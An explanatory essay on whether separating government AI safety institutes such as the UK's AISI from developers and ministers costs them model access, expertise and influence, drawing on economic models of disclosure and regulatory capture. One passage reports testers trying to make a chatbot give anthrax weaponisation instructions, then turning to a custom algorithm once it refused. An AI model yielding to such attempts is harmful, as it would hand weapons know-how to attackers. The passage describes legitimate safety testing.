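# Whether insulating AI safety bodies costs them model access, expertise and influence

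## What insulation means and what it is said to cost

Governments in several countries run technical bodies that test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models for dangerous abilities, often before the public can use them. These bodies depend heavily on outsiders. Private companies own the models and compete for the people who know how to test them, and a worrying result has no effect unless a minister or a company acts on it. The British and American bodies both developed inside government departments that also promote the AI industry, and both work closely with the companies they test. Some people want to separate them further from industry and from government efforts to promote growth, so that nobody can pressure the testers. Others reply that the testers get models, staff and ministers' attention through these close ties, and would lose all three if they were separated.

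### What a safety institute does

A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks, usually without power to regulate. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes an initial group of three, in the UK, the US and Japan. Testing is central to their work, but they also do research, help write technical standards, and connect their governments with industry and with each other. The British institute is the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The American one was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026.

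The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a test at AISI's London offices in which four experts tried to make a chatbot give instructions for producing anthrax as a weapon, then turned to a custom algorithm when it refused. Such tests help most when there is still time to fix the model, so institutes want pre-deployment access, which is permission to test a model before its public release. The depth of access depends on what the developer (the company that builds the model) allows or the law requires. A tester may get an ordinary chat window, a version without safety filters, or a view of the model's internal workings.

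Access is voluntary when the developer grants it by agreement and can withdraw it, and statutory when a public body can demand it by law. Britain relies on voluntary access. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of MPs, noted in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models before release nor action when public and company safety assessments differ. Ritchie writes in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that AISI cannot compel a company to engage with it and has no powers of its own to respond to a serious risk. Its influence therefore depends on persuading ministers, officials and developers.

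### Three distances

Insulation means rules or structures that separate a safety body from bodies promoting AI, from developers, or from politicians. People who argue about "independence" often conflate these separations. Separation from the ministry promoting AI depends on whether the minister in charge of the safety body also has to deliver investment and growth. Separation from developers depends on agreements, money, shared staff and habit. Separation from politicians depends on who can direct the safety body's findings, staff or publications. Political control means that politicians direct them.

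A safety body can be insulated from one source of influence and close to another. In July 2026 AISI moved from the UK's technology department, which is responsible for growing the AI sector, to the Cabinet Office, which works for the prime minister. The move brought it closer to elected leaders. That September the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also be security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. Leung once led the governance team at OpenAI, and changing departments does not alter that kind of tie. AISI's separation from promoting the industry is also incomplete, because the minister for AI serves in both the Cabinet Office and the business department.

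By contrast, the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper from a London think tank, proposed making AISI an arm's-length body with "operational freedom and limited political control" so that it could keep a productive relationship with industry. This would place AISI far from politicians and close to developers. Someone who fears industry more than ministers could also use the word "independence" for the opposite arrangement, which they would prefer.

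Governments have six main tools for setting these distances.

- **Location.** The choice of department decides which minister the institute answers to and whose other goals its findings might embarrass.
- **Budget.** Money that Parliament or the Treasury commits for years ahead is harder for a displeased minister to cut. AISI reported £66 million a year and long-term commitments in 2026. The Tony Blair Institute paper also saw a strong case for industry contributions to safety testing, which could ease dependence on the Treasury and increase dependence on developers.
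- **Appointments.** Somebody chooses the director and can dismiss the director, and fixed terms limit that power.
- **Publication rights.** An institute may or may not need a minister's or a developer's consent before it publishes a result.
- **Conflict-of-interest rules.** These cover shareholdings, outside roles, and jobs before and after public service. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from its chair, Chi Onwurah, asked how Matt Clifford could take a global lobbying role at Anthropic and still chair ARIA, a public research funder. Onwurah asked whether some conflicts are too serious for recusal to manage.
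- **Legal powers.** A statute can protect a body's existence, give it a right to demand models, or let it impose penalties.

A body can be legally independent without having regulatory power. The National Data Guardian, which the Tony Blair Institute paper offers as a model for AISI, has statutory independence from the UK health department and issues guidance, but a different office holds enforcement power.

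### The case against insulation

Different people hold different parts of this case, and few of them defend all of it.

Insulation is said to reduce access because developers own their models and AISI has no legal right to them. The business committee points out that most of the leading models come from American and Chinese firms beyond the UK's jurisdiction. Developers therefore choose whether to share their models. On this view, they are more likely to do so if they trust the institute to guard their trade secrets, bring problems to them first and leave punishment to others. That trust depends on regular dealings, so if insulation reduces them, developers give access later, in less depth or not at all.

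Araujo and colleagues hold most of this view. They call collaboration with leading companies essential for testing the newest models, and suggest that institutes collaborate better when other agencies regulate. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, says AISI's trust with developers gave it a level of access that no other independent body had reached. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made a more general argument in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, warning that a separate international safety research project could struggle to get adequate access to models. The paper's eleven authors included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who knew how developers saw the matter and also had an interest in it.

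All of this concerns closeness to developers and freedom from enforcement duties. It gives little support to the idea that an institute needs to sit in the ministry that promotes AI. The UK government once thought legal independence would improve access. SCL, a society for technology lawyers, reported in *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* that ministers planned to put AISI on a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary work with developers. The disagreement is about what developers fear. If they fear fines, regulatory powers will reduce an institute's access, but if they fear that a minister will leak their secrets or use a test result for political ends, distance from ministers should improve it.

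Insulation is also said to make it harder to recruit experts. Much of the skill needed to test a frontier model develops inside the companies that build them, so an institute has to recruit there. It cannot easily match their pay, so it offers early access to new models, computing power and a chance to shape policy. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would shrink the pool of candidates, and distance from ministers would make the job less attractive to those who remain. The AI Security Institute (AISI) presents itself in a way that fits this account. In 2026 it described itself as a research organisation "in the heart of the UK government" and said it had more than 100 technical staff, leaders who had run teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and backing from the prime minister's office. Geoffrey Irving, its departing chief scientist, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that the job brings "lots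 of access to very senior government decision makers". That passage is meant to recruit people, so it is better evidence of what AISI thinks will attract them than of what does. Irving also says that some of AISI's work is good because it is an independent research organisation, which suggests that independence attracts people too. Ho and colleagues doubted whether it was worth drawing safety researchers away from the developers.

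The argument about influence is that ministers listen to people they already know while a decision is still open. An institute inside government hears about the decision early and can put its evidence in the form officials need, whereas an outside body publishes a report and waits. Irving recalls being asked, within days of arriving, to check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, the voluntary safety pledges that developers made in 2024. A more public case came in November 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham read to a parliamentary committee from a letter that AISI had sent the day before (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The letter warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to control them. Burnham said that the resulting intervention came from AISI and from conversations with developers and other leaders, so the letter's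 own effect is hard to judge.

However, at least one body is said to have suffered from a lack of independence. The UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body on data and AI, was meant to become independent but never did, and the Tony Blair Institute paper says this made it less effective.

### The capture objection

Capture is a public body's steady shift towards serving the industry it oversees instead of the public. It can happen without bribery or even bad faith. Critics of insulation accept much of the account above but draw the opposite conclusion for each of access, expertise and influence.

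If access is a favour, the institute may soften a finding, delay a publication, or avoid asking for a deeper look at a model, because access to the next model depends on the developer's goodwill. It then keeps its access but gets less out of it. Economists have built formal models of this exchange of information for leniency.

Recruiting experts from AI developers raises concerns about the revolving door, the movement of staff between a public body and the firms it oversees. Recruits who hope to return to a developer have a reason to be lenient, and those who don't may still take the developer's outlook for granted. When Irving left Google DeepMind for AISI, Irving believed that most of the worthwhile technical safety research belonged inside companies. Irving now calls this "a bad take", blames "AI lab blinders", and says that groupthink helps to keep the companies' safety work within a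 narrow range of strategies. One person's recollection cannot show how common such habits are, but it does show that an expert can bring them into government and lose them there.

Influence may suffer if voluntary testing takes the place of rules. Ministers who can point to an institute with access to the latest models may feel less need to legislate, which suits the developers. Araujo and colleagues report this concern, along with the fear that closeness between officials and companies distorts enforcement, but their discussion gives no example of an institute softening a finding. *Signals in the Noise* draws on their work to make the same point, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

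Political control is a separate danger. A minister who wants a developer's investment can hold back a report or replace a director unprompted, and an institute that is safe from ministers can still be beholden to the companies. Legal powers don't guarantee independence either. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), which discusses licensed private bodies that would check AI systems, argues that a mandate without sound institutional design leaves oversight open to capture. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes third-party auditors with deep and secure access to companies' non-public information, partly so that the public need not rely entirely on governments for expertise. If that can work, an assessor can have deep access without being part of government.

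### Other reasons why developers share models

The case against insulation treats closeness as the cause of access. Developers have at least four other reasons to let an institute in.

The simplest reason developers cooperate is that they get free expert testing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls third-party testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem" in *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article from the foreign-policy think tank CEPA. Governments also know things that companies do not. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's founding document for AISI, says that only governments can run tests related to national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. A developer may therefore have no other way to find out whether its model would help somebody build a weapon. Cooperating can also help a company's reputation, because it can tell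 customers and investors that a government has examined its product. Lastly, a developer may cooperate in the hope that voluntary testing will keep binding regulation away.

These reasons have different implications for insulation.

| Why developers share | What insulation would do to access | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | Reduce it | Access shrinks after an institute moves away from the promoting ministry or from developers, with staff and powers unchanged |
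| Free expert testing | Little, if the staff stay | Access follows the quality of the testers, and skilled evaluators outside government get models too |
| Classified knowledge | Little, if the institute stays inside government | Developers allow deeper tests for biological, chemical and cyber risks than for other subjects |
| Reputation | Possibly increase it | Developers publicise the tests and favour testers whom the public regards as independent |
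| Hope of avoiding regulation | Depends on whether new legal powers come with it | Access widens when a bill looks likely and narrows when the government drops it |

Several of these can be true at once, and the same facts can fit more than one. Classified knowledge also comes from closeness, in this case to the security services. An institute could keep its clearances if it left an industry ministry, but would be unlikely to keep them if it left government altogether.

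In *MPs on AI*, Rowe reports a parliamentary committee's 2024 finding that AISI had been unable to get some developers' models for pre-deployment testing, despite an agreement at the previous November's summit. This is early evidence against the simplest version of the closeness account. AISI's place in government was the same for every developer, so it cannot alone explain why some shared their models and others did not, though it may still have helped with those that did.

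Better tests are hard to find. Only a handful of institutes exist, and even fewer test leading models before release. When one of them moves or gets a new mandate, other things usually change in the same months, such as ministers, laws, the models or the public mood. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six arrangements for governing AI, including AISI, and cautions that six cases can support a pattern but not establish a cause.

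Secrecy makes the problem worse, because developers and institutes keep most terms of access private to protect trade secrets and sometimes national security. An outsider may learn that a test took place without learning which version of the model the testers had, for how long, or what they asked for and did not get. Successful cooperation also gets more publicity than refusal, which biases the public record towards the view that closeness works. Companies can also limit what the public sees after a test. In the exchange with Burnham, Byrne complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

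## Economic models of information-sharing and capture

Economists have studied both sides of this dispute for decades, using examples such as trucking and diamond sales rather than AI. Some asked when a well-informed firm will tell an official what it knows, and others asked why officials come to serve the firms they oversee. Their theories have different implications for insulation, depending on a few assumptions that can be checked against the facts: whether a developer can prove what it says, whether an institute can tell that something is missing, and who else sees the evidence.

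### Why industries seek influence

*The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971) treats the state's power to compel people as a resource that industries try to use. A government can pay an industry subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. This can happen in a democracy because the industry's gains are concentrated while everyone else's losses are spread thinly. Quotas on imported oil cost the United States $5 billion or more a year, but few voters lost enough to make it worth learning how the quotas worked, while the oil industry gained enough to justify learning and lobbying.

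Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks had begun to take freight from the railways. The limits were looser in states where farmers owned more trucks, and in states where the railways carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and therefore competed with the trains.

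Later writers have qualified Stigler's thesis. A retrospective in ProMarket, published by Chicago's Stigler Center, says that his famous line about acquisition overclaims. Carrigan and Coglianese, in a chapter on Stigler's article, point out that it never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although readers now identify it with the idea. Conversable Economist's blog post *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports that the economist Sam Peltzman accepts Stigler's insight but not as an absolute rule. Peltzman observes that even worthwhile safety rules can favour large firms, because small ones struggle to pay for compliance. For example, the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their cost drove many smaller banks out.

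A safety institute without regulatory powers has less to offer an industry than the bodies Stigler studied, because it cannot license developers or keep out rivals. But it can still give a favourable verdict, and its existence can serve as an argument against legislation. Stigler thought it useless to preach to officials about serving the public. He argued that to get a different commission, reformers had to change its political support and stop rewarding its members for their services to the industry. This supports insulation, but it leaves out the industry's control of information, which is a daily problem for AISI and CAISI.

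### When a developer cannot prove what it says

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a sender who knows something and a receiver who has to act on it, when the two want somewhat different actions. The sender can send any message without penalty and the receiver cannot verify it, so economists call it cheap talk. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only which of several bands the truth falls in. The further apart the two parties' aims are, the fewer and coarser the bands, and the less the receiver learns. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct one.

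This is the best theoretical support for the view that closeness brings information. It also shows what closeness costs, as an invented example makes clear. Suppose that a model's safety is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. At 0 the model is too dangerous to release in any form, and at 1 anybody could use it without safeguards. The developer knows the number. The institute does not, and has to recommend how freely to release the model, on the same scale. The public wants the recommendation to equal the truth. The developer wants it to be higher by b = 0.3. An institute that has moved a distance d towards the developer aims for the truth plus d. Everybody dislikes misses in proportion to their square, so a miss twice as large is four times as bad. The average loss to the public is then

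1/(12N²) + (b − d)²(N² − 1)/3 + d²

where N is the number of bands that the developer's reports can distinguish: the smallest integer that is at least −½ + ½√(1 + 2/(b − d)). The formula takes the most informative equilibrium. Its first two terms measure what the institute still does not know after hearing from the developer, and d² is the price of an institute that leans the developer's way.

With no closeness (d = 0), N is 1 and the developer's reports are worthless. If the institute believed any report of extreme danger and responded with a recommendation near 0, a developer whose model was really at 0 would still want 0.3. By keeping quiet, it would get a recommendation of about 0.5, which is closer to 0.3 than 0 is. So even the developer with the most dangerous model keeps quiet, the institute always recommends 0.5, and the public loses 0.083 on average.

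If the institute moves halfway toward the developer's position (d = 0.15), the developer will truthfully report whether the true value is below 0.2. The institute recommends 0.25 if it is and 0.75 if it isn't. When the true value is 0.1, for example, the developer wants 0.4, which is closer to 0.25 than to 0.75, so it reports the low value. The public's loss falls to 0.066, even though each recommendation is now on average 0.15 too generous. If the institute moves the whole way (d = 0.3), the developer has no reason to hide anything and reports the exact value. But the institute then does exactly what the developer wants, and the public's loss rises to 0.090, which is higher than with an institute that hadn't moved and had learned nothing.

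A small lean toward the developer, up to d = 0.05, leaves the public worse off because the developer still shares no useful information. Leaning toward the developer is better for the public than remaining uninformed only when d is between about 0.06 and 0.27. This pattern depends heavily on how far apart the developer and the public were at the start.

| Developer's bias (b) | Loss with no closeness | Loss with the institute halfway | Loss with full capture |
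|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.041 | 0.040 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.066 | 0.090 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.101 | 0.160 |

Full capture is worse than ignorance only when b is above about 0.29, and above about 0.35 no amount of closeness helps. People who accept the whole theory can therefore still disagree about whether an institute should be close to developers or distant from them, depending on how far they think developers' aims differ from the public's. Nobody has measured b for an AI developer, and it probably differs between a cyber test that the company would like to pass honestly and a finding that would delay its main product by six months.

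Dessein (2002) reached a related result in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*. A principal does better to delegate a decision to a better-informed agent than to ask for advice, provided that the conflict between them is small compared with the principal's uncertainty. Dessein also found cases where it is best to give control to an intermediary, roughly the role of the halfway institute. Delegation may lose its advantage when the decision is yes-or-no, as many decisions about releasing a model are. *Accept or Reject* analyses a principal who can only approve or refuse a project. The agent recommends some fairly unpromising projects, but also enough promising ones that the principal still does best to follow the advice. Delegating then gives the same outcome as taking advice, and a more biased agent gets more bad projects approved.

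Laboratory experiments support the direction of Crawford and Sobel's result but not its size. In *An experimental study of strategic information transmission*, messages became less informative as the players' preferences diverged. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* found that senders revealed more, and receivers relied on their messages more, than the theory allows. If companies behaved like these players, an institute at a distance from them would learn more than the formula implies and have less need to move closer. But company lawyers read messages before they go out, so the comparison overstates how much companies would reveal.

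The theory supports closeness only insofar as it changes what the institute wants, because d represents that change. Regular meetings, a secure room for model weights, or a habit of warning the developer before publication need not change what the institute wants. They may make it easier for the developer to give access, which is a real benefit but one that falls outside this theory. A change in what the developer wants could also reduce the public's loss. If liability law or the fear of a scandal halved the developer's bias to 0.15 while the institute's preferences stayed the same, the public's loss would be 0.043, compared with 0.066 under closeness.

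### When the institute can check the facts

Assuming that somebody can check the firm's statements is enough to reverse the advice. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, make this assumption, so in their models the firm can stay silent or be vague but cannot lie.

In Grossman's example, a seller offers apples in closed boxes that hold up to 100. If the seller says that a box holds at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. The seller foresees this and so states the true number, even as a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again.

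The same reasoning applies to safety scores. Suppose developers' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the institute at first assumes that any developer that stays silent has an average score, 0.5. Developers above 0.5 then disclose their scores, which leaves the silent ones with an average of 0.25. Once the institute lowers its assumption to 0.25, developers between 0.25 and 0.5 also gain by disclosing. This repeats until only the developer with the lowest score has nothing to gain. Milgrom proved a general version, in which the listener's "extreme skepticism" forces full disclosure, and gave a regulated firm facing a regulator as one case it could describe.

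On this theory, an institute that gives developers the benefit of the doubt learns less, because this process stops at the first step and the institute never hears from the bottom half. The institute needs developers to expect that it will assume the worst about whatever they leave out, but it need not be hostile.

The result holds only under narrow conditions, which both economists stated openly. Grossman's argument covers facts that take almost no money or effort to communicate and verify, and that a third party can also verify. But giving access to an AI model takes engineers' time and risks leaking trade secrets. A developer may therefore refuse for innocent reasons, and the institute cannot fairly treat a refusal as an admission of guilt.

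Milgrom's proof also requires the buyer to know that the seller has the information. In effect, it lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". A developer that never ran a test has no result to report, and one that expects a bad result can choose not to run the test. Silence could then mean either a bad result or no result, and an institute that cannot tell which will sometimes blame a developer that has no bad result to hide.

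Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the available facts. The seller then shows the most favourable ones. The buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst fact shown, but still learns less than if they could take in everything. An institute with three weeks and a small team is in much the same position if the developer chooses which tests to prepare for.

Lastly, scepticism has to hurt the firm. In Milgrom's model, the buyer responds to silence by buying less. An institute that can only advise has no purchases to cut, so its doubts matter to a developer only if ministers, customers or investors know that the developer refused to disclose information and share those doubts.

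Grossman argued that warranties can get around some of these problems when buyers cannot check quality at the time of sale but can later see whether the product breaks. Buyers can infer that a product is poor if the seller offers less than full cover. A developer could similarly accept full liability for harm that its model causes. But Grossman assumed that buyers do nothing to cause the breakdown, whereas people misuse AI models on purpose. Also, a developer can pay for a catastrophe only up to what the company is worth.

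### Which theory fits access to an AI model

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theoretical work on direct communication into models of provable claims and models of unprovable ones, then examines the intermediate case, in which a sender can lie but loses something by doing so. Dealings between institutes and developers involve both kinds of claim.

Access to the model is mostly a matter of provable facts. Testers who have the model can try to extract instructions for a weapon and see what it produces, so they don't have to take the developer's word for it. They also know whether the developer gave them access. The disclosure theory therefore fits the decision to grant access better, and under that theory an institute has no reason to move towards the developer's aims.

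Much of what makes a test useful is harder to prove. The developer's staff know which odd behaviour worried them during training, which safeguards they added last week, and whether the version under test matches the one they plan to release. They can leave any of this out, and the institute may never notice. Cheap talk describes this situation better, and shared aims do help. The case for closeness to developers is therefore stronger as a way to get depth and candour than as a way to get access. It also weakens as the testers improve, because skilled people with enough time can check claims they once had to trust.

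### Why an institute might hide what it finds

Both theories of communication stop once the institute has learned something. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) covers what happens next. In its theory, the agency and the legislature that relies on it are separate parties, and the agency may side with the firm.

The model involves a firm, Congress and an agency. The firm knows whether its costs are low or high. Congress does not, so it has to offer terms that a high-cost firm would accept, and these leave a low-cost firm with extra profit. The agency sometimes discovers the firm's true costs. It cannot invent evidence, but it can claim to have found nothing. If it discovers that costs are low, an honest report would eliminate the extra profit, so the firm will give anything up to that amount to keep the agency silent. It might offer the official money or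 a later job, or just avoid making trouble for them.

Congress can respond by rewarding the agency for its findings at least as generously as the firm would reward it for hiding them. It can also reduce what the firm stands to lose. Laffont and Tirole show that a legislature worried about capture will do this by giving the firm a contract with weak incentives, under which the firm keeps little of what it saves by being efficient. The firm becomes less efficient as a result, but it also gains less from the agency's silence.

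For a safety institute, the equivalent of the low-cost finding is evidence of a dangerous ability, and the developer's stake is what it would lose from a delay or bad publicity. That stake is smaller when the institute only advises and another agency has the power to impose penalties. This is a second reason for the division of labour that Araujo and colleagues favour, but the drawback is that a finding that does the developer no harm is easy to report because it changes little.

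The theory also implies that an agency's expertise does not by itself reduce an industry's power. An industry has more power when it wants inefficient regulation, and Laffont and Tirole measure that inefficiency by how much more the industry knows than Congress does. AISI could hire the best testers in the world, and ministers would still depend on what it chose to pass on. Better testers are also more likely to find something damaging, which gives the industry more to gain from keeping findings quiet. Laffont and Tirole also reject a simple reading of Stigler in which the highest bidder captures the agency, because even a rich industry gains little from paying an agency to hide facts that are already known.

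Statistical studies of staff moves are needed to establish whether officials trade leniency for jobs, but the theory doesn't depend on a conscious trade. An official who has come to see things as the firm does will leave out the same finding as one who hopes to work there.

### Repeated dealings and a third party

Institutes and developers deal with each other over every new model, and this repetition changes how both behave. *Tripartism* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1991) starts from a repeated game between a regulator and a firm. In any single encounter, the firm gains by evading the rules and the regulator gains by enforcing them to the letter, whatever the other side does. Both would be better off if the firm complied in good faith and the regulator was flexible. Such cooperation can last over many encounters because each side can punish a betrayal the next time they meet.

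Familiar people, wide discretion and a long future together support honest cooperation, but they also let a firm reward an official for overlooking problems. The standard remedies for capture are to limit officials' discretion, have one agency cover several industries, and rotate staff. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that each of these also makes cooperation harder to build. Safety institutes have none of the three remedies by design, since they deal with one industry, choose their own tests, and depend on a small number of specialists whom they could hardly move to work on another industry.

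This is the most direct statement of the dilemma in the economic literature. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed resolving it by keeping the close relationship between regulator and firm but adding a public interest group, which would have the regulator's information, a seat at the negotiations, and the same right to take the firm to court. A firm that captures the regulator then gains little, because the group can still act. The regulator can remain flexible where that serves the public, because the group can tell when it doesn't. A zealous group could wreck the cooperation, and firms could capture the group too, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted rival groups to be able to compete for the role.

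They also concluded, to their own surprise, that some forms of capture are desirable. For instance, a firm may get an agency to consider costs that the agency had wrongly ignored. The halfway institute in the cheap-talk example is a different kind of desirable capture, since its slight lean towards the developer does more good than harm.

For AI, the third party might be an independent evaluator, a committee of MPs with security clearance, or another country's institute. The choice is harder than in most industries because some of the evidence would help people build weapons, so the third party cannot publish everything it sees. An outsider who learns that a test took place but not what it found can perform very little of the role Ayres and Braithwaite proposed.

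Adding informants can also reduce how much each one reveals. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) studies several senders who each decide how much to disclose. If hiding or faking information is costly, then under some conditions each sender reveals more when the others do. If disclosing is costly, each reveals less when the others reveal more, and the receiver can end up worse off. A developer that has to build a secure testing environment for every outside group may therefore share less with each. Penalties for concealment encourage disclosure, which suggests that third parties work better when combined with legal duties than alone.

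### What the theories predict for safety institutes

| Theory | Under voluntary access | What statutory access changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk (Crawford and Sobel) | Developers volunteer more to an institute that shares more of their aims, unless the conflict is too wide | The institute relies less on candour, so leaning towards developers is worth less |
| Disclosure (Grossman; Milgrom) | A sceptical institute gets more than a trusting one, if refusal costs the developer something | Developers lose the option of silence, which matters most where silence has innocent explanations |
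| Hidden findings (Laffont and Tirole) | An institute may keep its access and report less, above all when a finding would be expensive | The institute finds more, so its silence becomes more valuable |
| Repeated dealings (Ayres and Braithwaite) | Stable staff and discretion encourage both cooperation and capture | The institute can respond when a developer stops cooperating, but outsiders still need to see the evidence |

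The cheap-talk example shows roughly how strong a legal power would have to be. Suppose that a law lets the institute discover the truth for itself in a random share of cases, and that it relies on the developer's word in the rest. With b = 0.3 and no closeness, the developer's word conveys no information, so the public's loss is 0.083 multiplied by the share of cases in which the power fails. The power has to succeed in only 21% of cases to match the best that closeness could do by itself. If it succeeds in more than about 56%, the institute should not lean towards the developer at all, because leaning would distort its decisions in the cases where it knows the truth, in return for slightly more information from the developer in the others.

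Defenders of voluntary access can answer with the same arithmetic. A developer with a bias of 0.15 tells a neutral institute a fair amount and leaves the public with a loss of 0.043. If a new law made that developer's lawyers stop all informal conversation, the power would have to succeed in 48% of cases for the public to be no worse off. The argument therefore depends on how candid developers are now and how much of that candour would survive a legal duty, and the example cannot settle either question.

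An institute that can demand everything but examine only a little of it is in the position of Milgrom's overloaded buyer. The developer can comply in full, and the institute can still miss the important fact among thousands of pages. An institute with legal powers needs skilled staff at least as much as one without them, because it has to know what to ask for. If insulation drives those people away, the institute will lose some of the benefit of its powers.

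Statutory access helps least when an institute hides its findings. It gives the institute the evidence, but passing that evidence on requires a right to publish or a third party that has the same evidence. Laffont and Tirole also assume that the politicians in charge want to hear the truth, but a minister who has just announced a developer's new data centre may not. The institute's silence then suits both the minister and the company, so rewarding the institute for reporting to that minister achieves nothing.

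## Hiring from the companies being tested

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has recruited specialists on a scale few governments have matched, so its hiring methods are a good test of the claim that insulation deprives a safety body of expertise. It had about 200 staff by June 2026, according to *Director AISI*, an advertisement for its next head. AISI describes its technical staff as the world's largest government team working on AI safety.

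### Pay and hiring rules

The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays technical salaries of £65,000 to £145,000, according to its August 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*. The top salary combines a civil service base of £74,605 with a "technical allowance" of £70,395. AISI also pays 28.97% of the base into a pension, which adds about £21,600 a year at the top salary. This is generous for public research. In the same month, The Alan Turing Institute (2026), Britain's national institute for data science and AI, offered £45,505 to £51,241 for a post in its defence and security directorate.

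AI developers pay far more than AISI. The Star reports that many AISI staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some of them called a government "tour of duty". A package of $2 million would be about ten times AISI's top rate, so no plausible rise in public pay would match it. People who could earn that much must come for other reasons. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving argued that coordination on AI was important and under-resourced.

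AISI also had to hire quickly. AI specialists expect to start a job about a week after applying, but the civil service normally has to hold a fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains how AISI avoided this requirement. The Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, can exempt appointments from open competition under section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act if the needs of the service justify it. The technology department argued that AISI had an urgent goal and that nobody else in government had the skills.

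The Commission then tried out "class approvals" with AISI. These let a department fill several posts of a defined type without asking permission for each person. In return, AISI put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews and reported regularly to the Commission. The Commission later raised the department's allowance of exempt appointments. AISI can also hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas, but the usual civil service nationality rules apply to its other posts.

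The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 AISI recruits at senior pay levels for April to September 2025, including the heads of testing and alignment and several engineers. All 15 had temporary appointments of 24 months. Temporary appointments help AISI hire quickly, but a new tester has to think about the next job fairly soon, and the obvious employers are the companies whose models they test.

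### Where the leaders came from and went

AISI's leaders have come from developers, universities, technology investment and the security services. Irving came from Google DeepMind and had also worked at Google Brain and OpenAI, as UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher* (2024) reported. Adam Beaumont, who became interim director in 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Henry de Zoete, who became director in August 2026, was a government adviser and technology founder.

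Some people who left their posts stayed in government. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Oliver Ilott, the founding director, had been promoted to interim director general for AI in the technology department, which then housed AISI. An official who hopes for a similar promotion has a reason to please the ministry. Moving an institute out of a ministry that promotes AI weakens this incentive but doesn't make a job at a developer any less attractive.

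These few prominent careers are weak evidence about the engineers who run the tests. Nobody appears to have published a count of AISI testers who later joined developers.

### What an insulated body could keep

AISI's pay did not depend on the technology department. The top salary was £145,000 in April 2025, when JobLeads' *Research Engineer- Control Team* advertised an AISI vacancy, and it was the same in August 2026, the month after AISI moved to the Cabinet Office. The base salary had risen by £5,835 and the allowance had fallen by the same amount. Both advertisements placed the job outside the normal civil service pay framework for digital staff. The Cabinet Office could also pay well for AI skills outside AISI. Dunton (2026), in *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director*, described one such vacancy.

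Independent regulators can use the hiring exemptions too. The Civil Service Commission's 2025 list includes 12 lawyers seconded from law firms to the Competition and Markets Authority, which makes decisions independently of ministers. Its *Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2* (2026) records the 24-month appointment of a data director at Ofwat, the water regulator. Having a powerful department to argue its case probably helped AISI in 2024, but the Commission has since extended class approvals to other organisations, so a new body's request would have precedent.

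The effect of insulation on access to computing power is harder to judge. The AI Security Institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing resources. Ministers could reserve a share for an institute anywhere in the public sector, but that institute would have to compete with researchers and companies for ministers' support, and a department that controls the computers can favour its own institute.

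Of the things an institute can offer recruits, influence depends most on being close to government. In August 2026 AISI was still promising "direct lines to No. 10". An institute in the Cabinet Office could make that promise at least as easily as one in a growth ministry, but one outside government could not. An outside institute would also find it harder to borrow staff from the intelligence agencies, though it might be able to pay more if the Treasury let it.

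So the need for expertise is a good reason to keep an institute inside or near government, but little reason to keep it in the department that promotes AI. However, the only evidence since the move is a few weeks of job advertisements. A fall in the quality of applicants would take longer to appear, and outsiders might never see it.

### Rules on conflicts of interest

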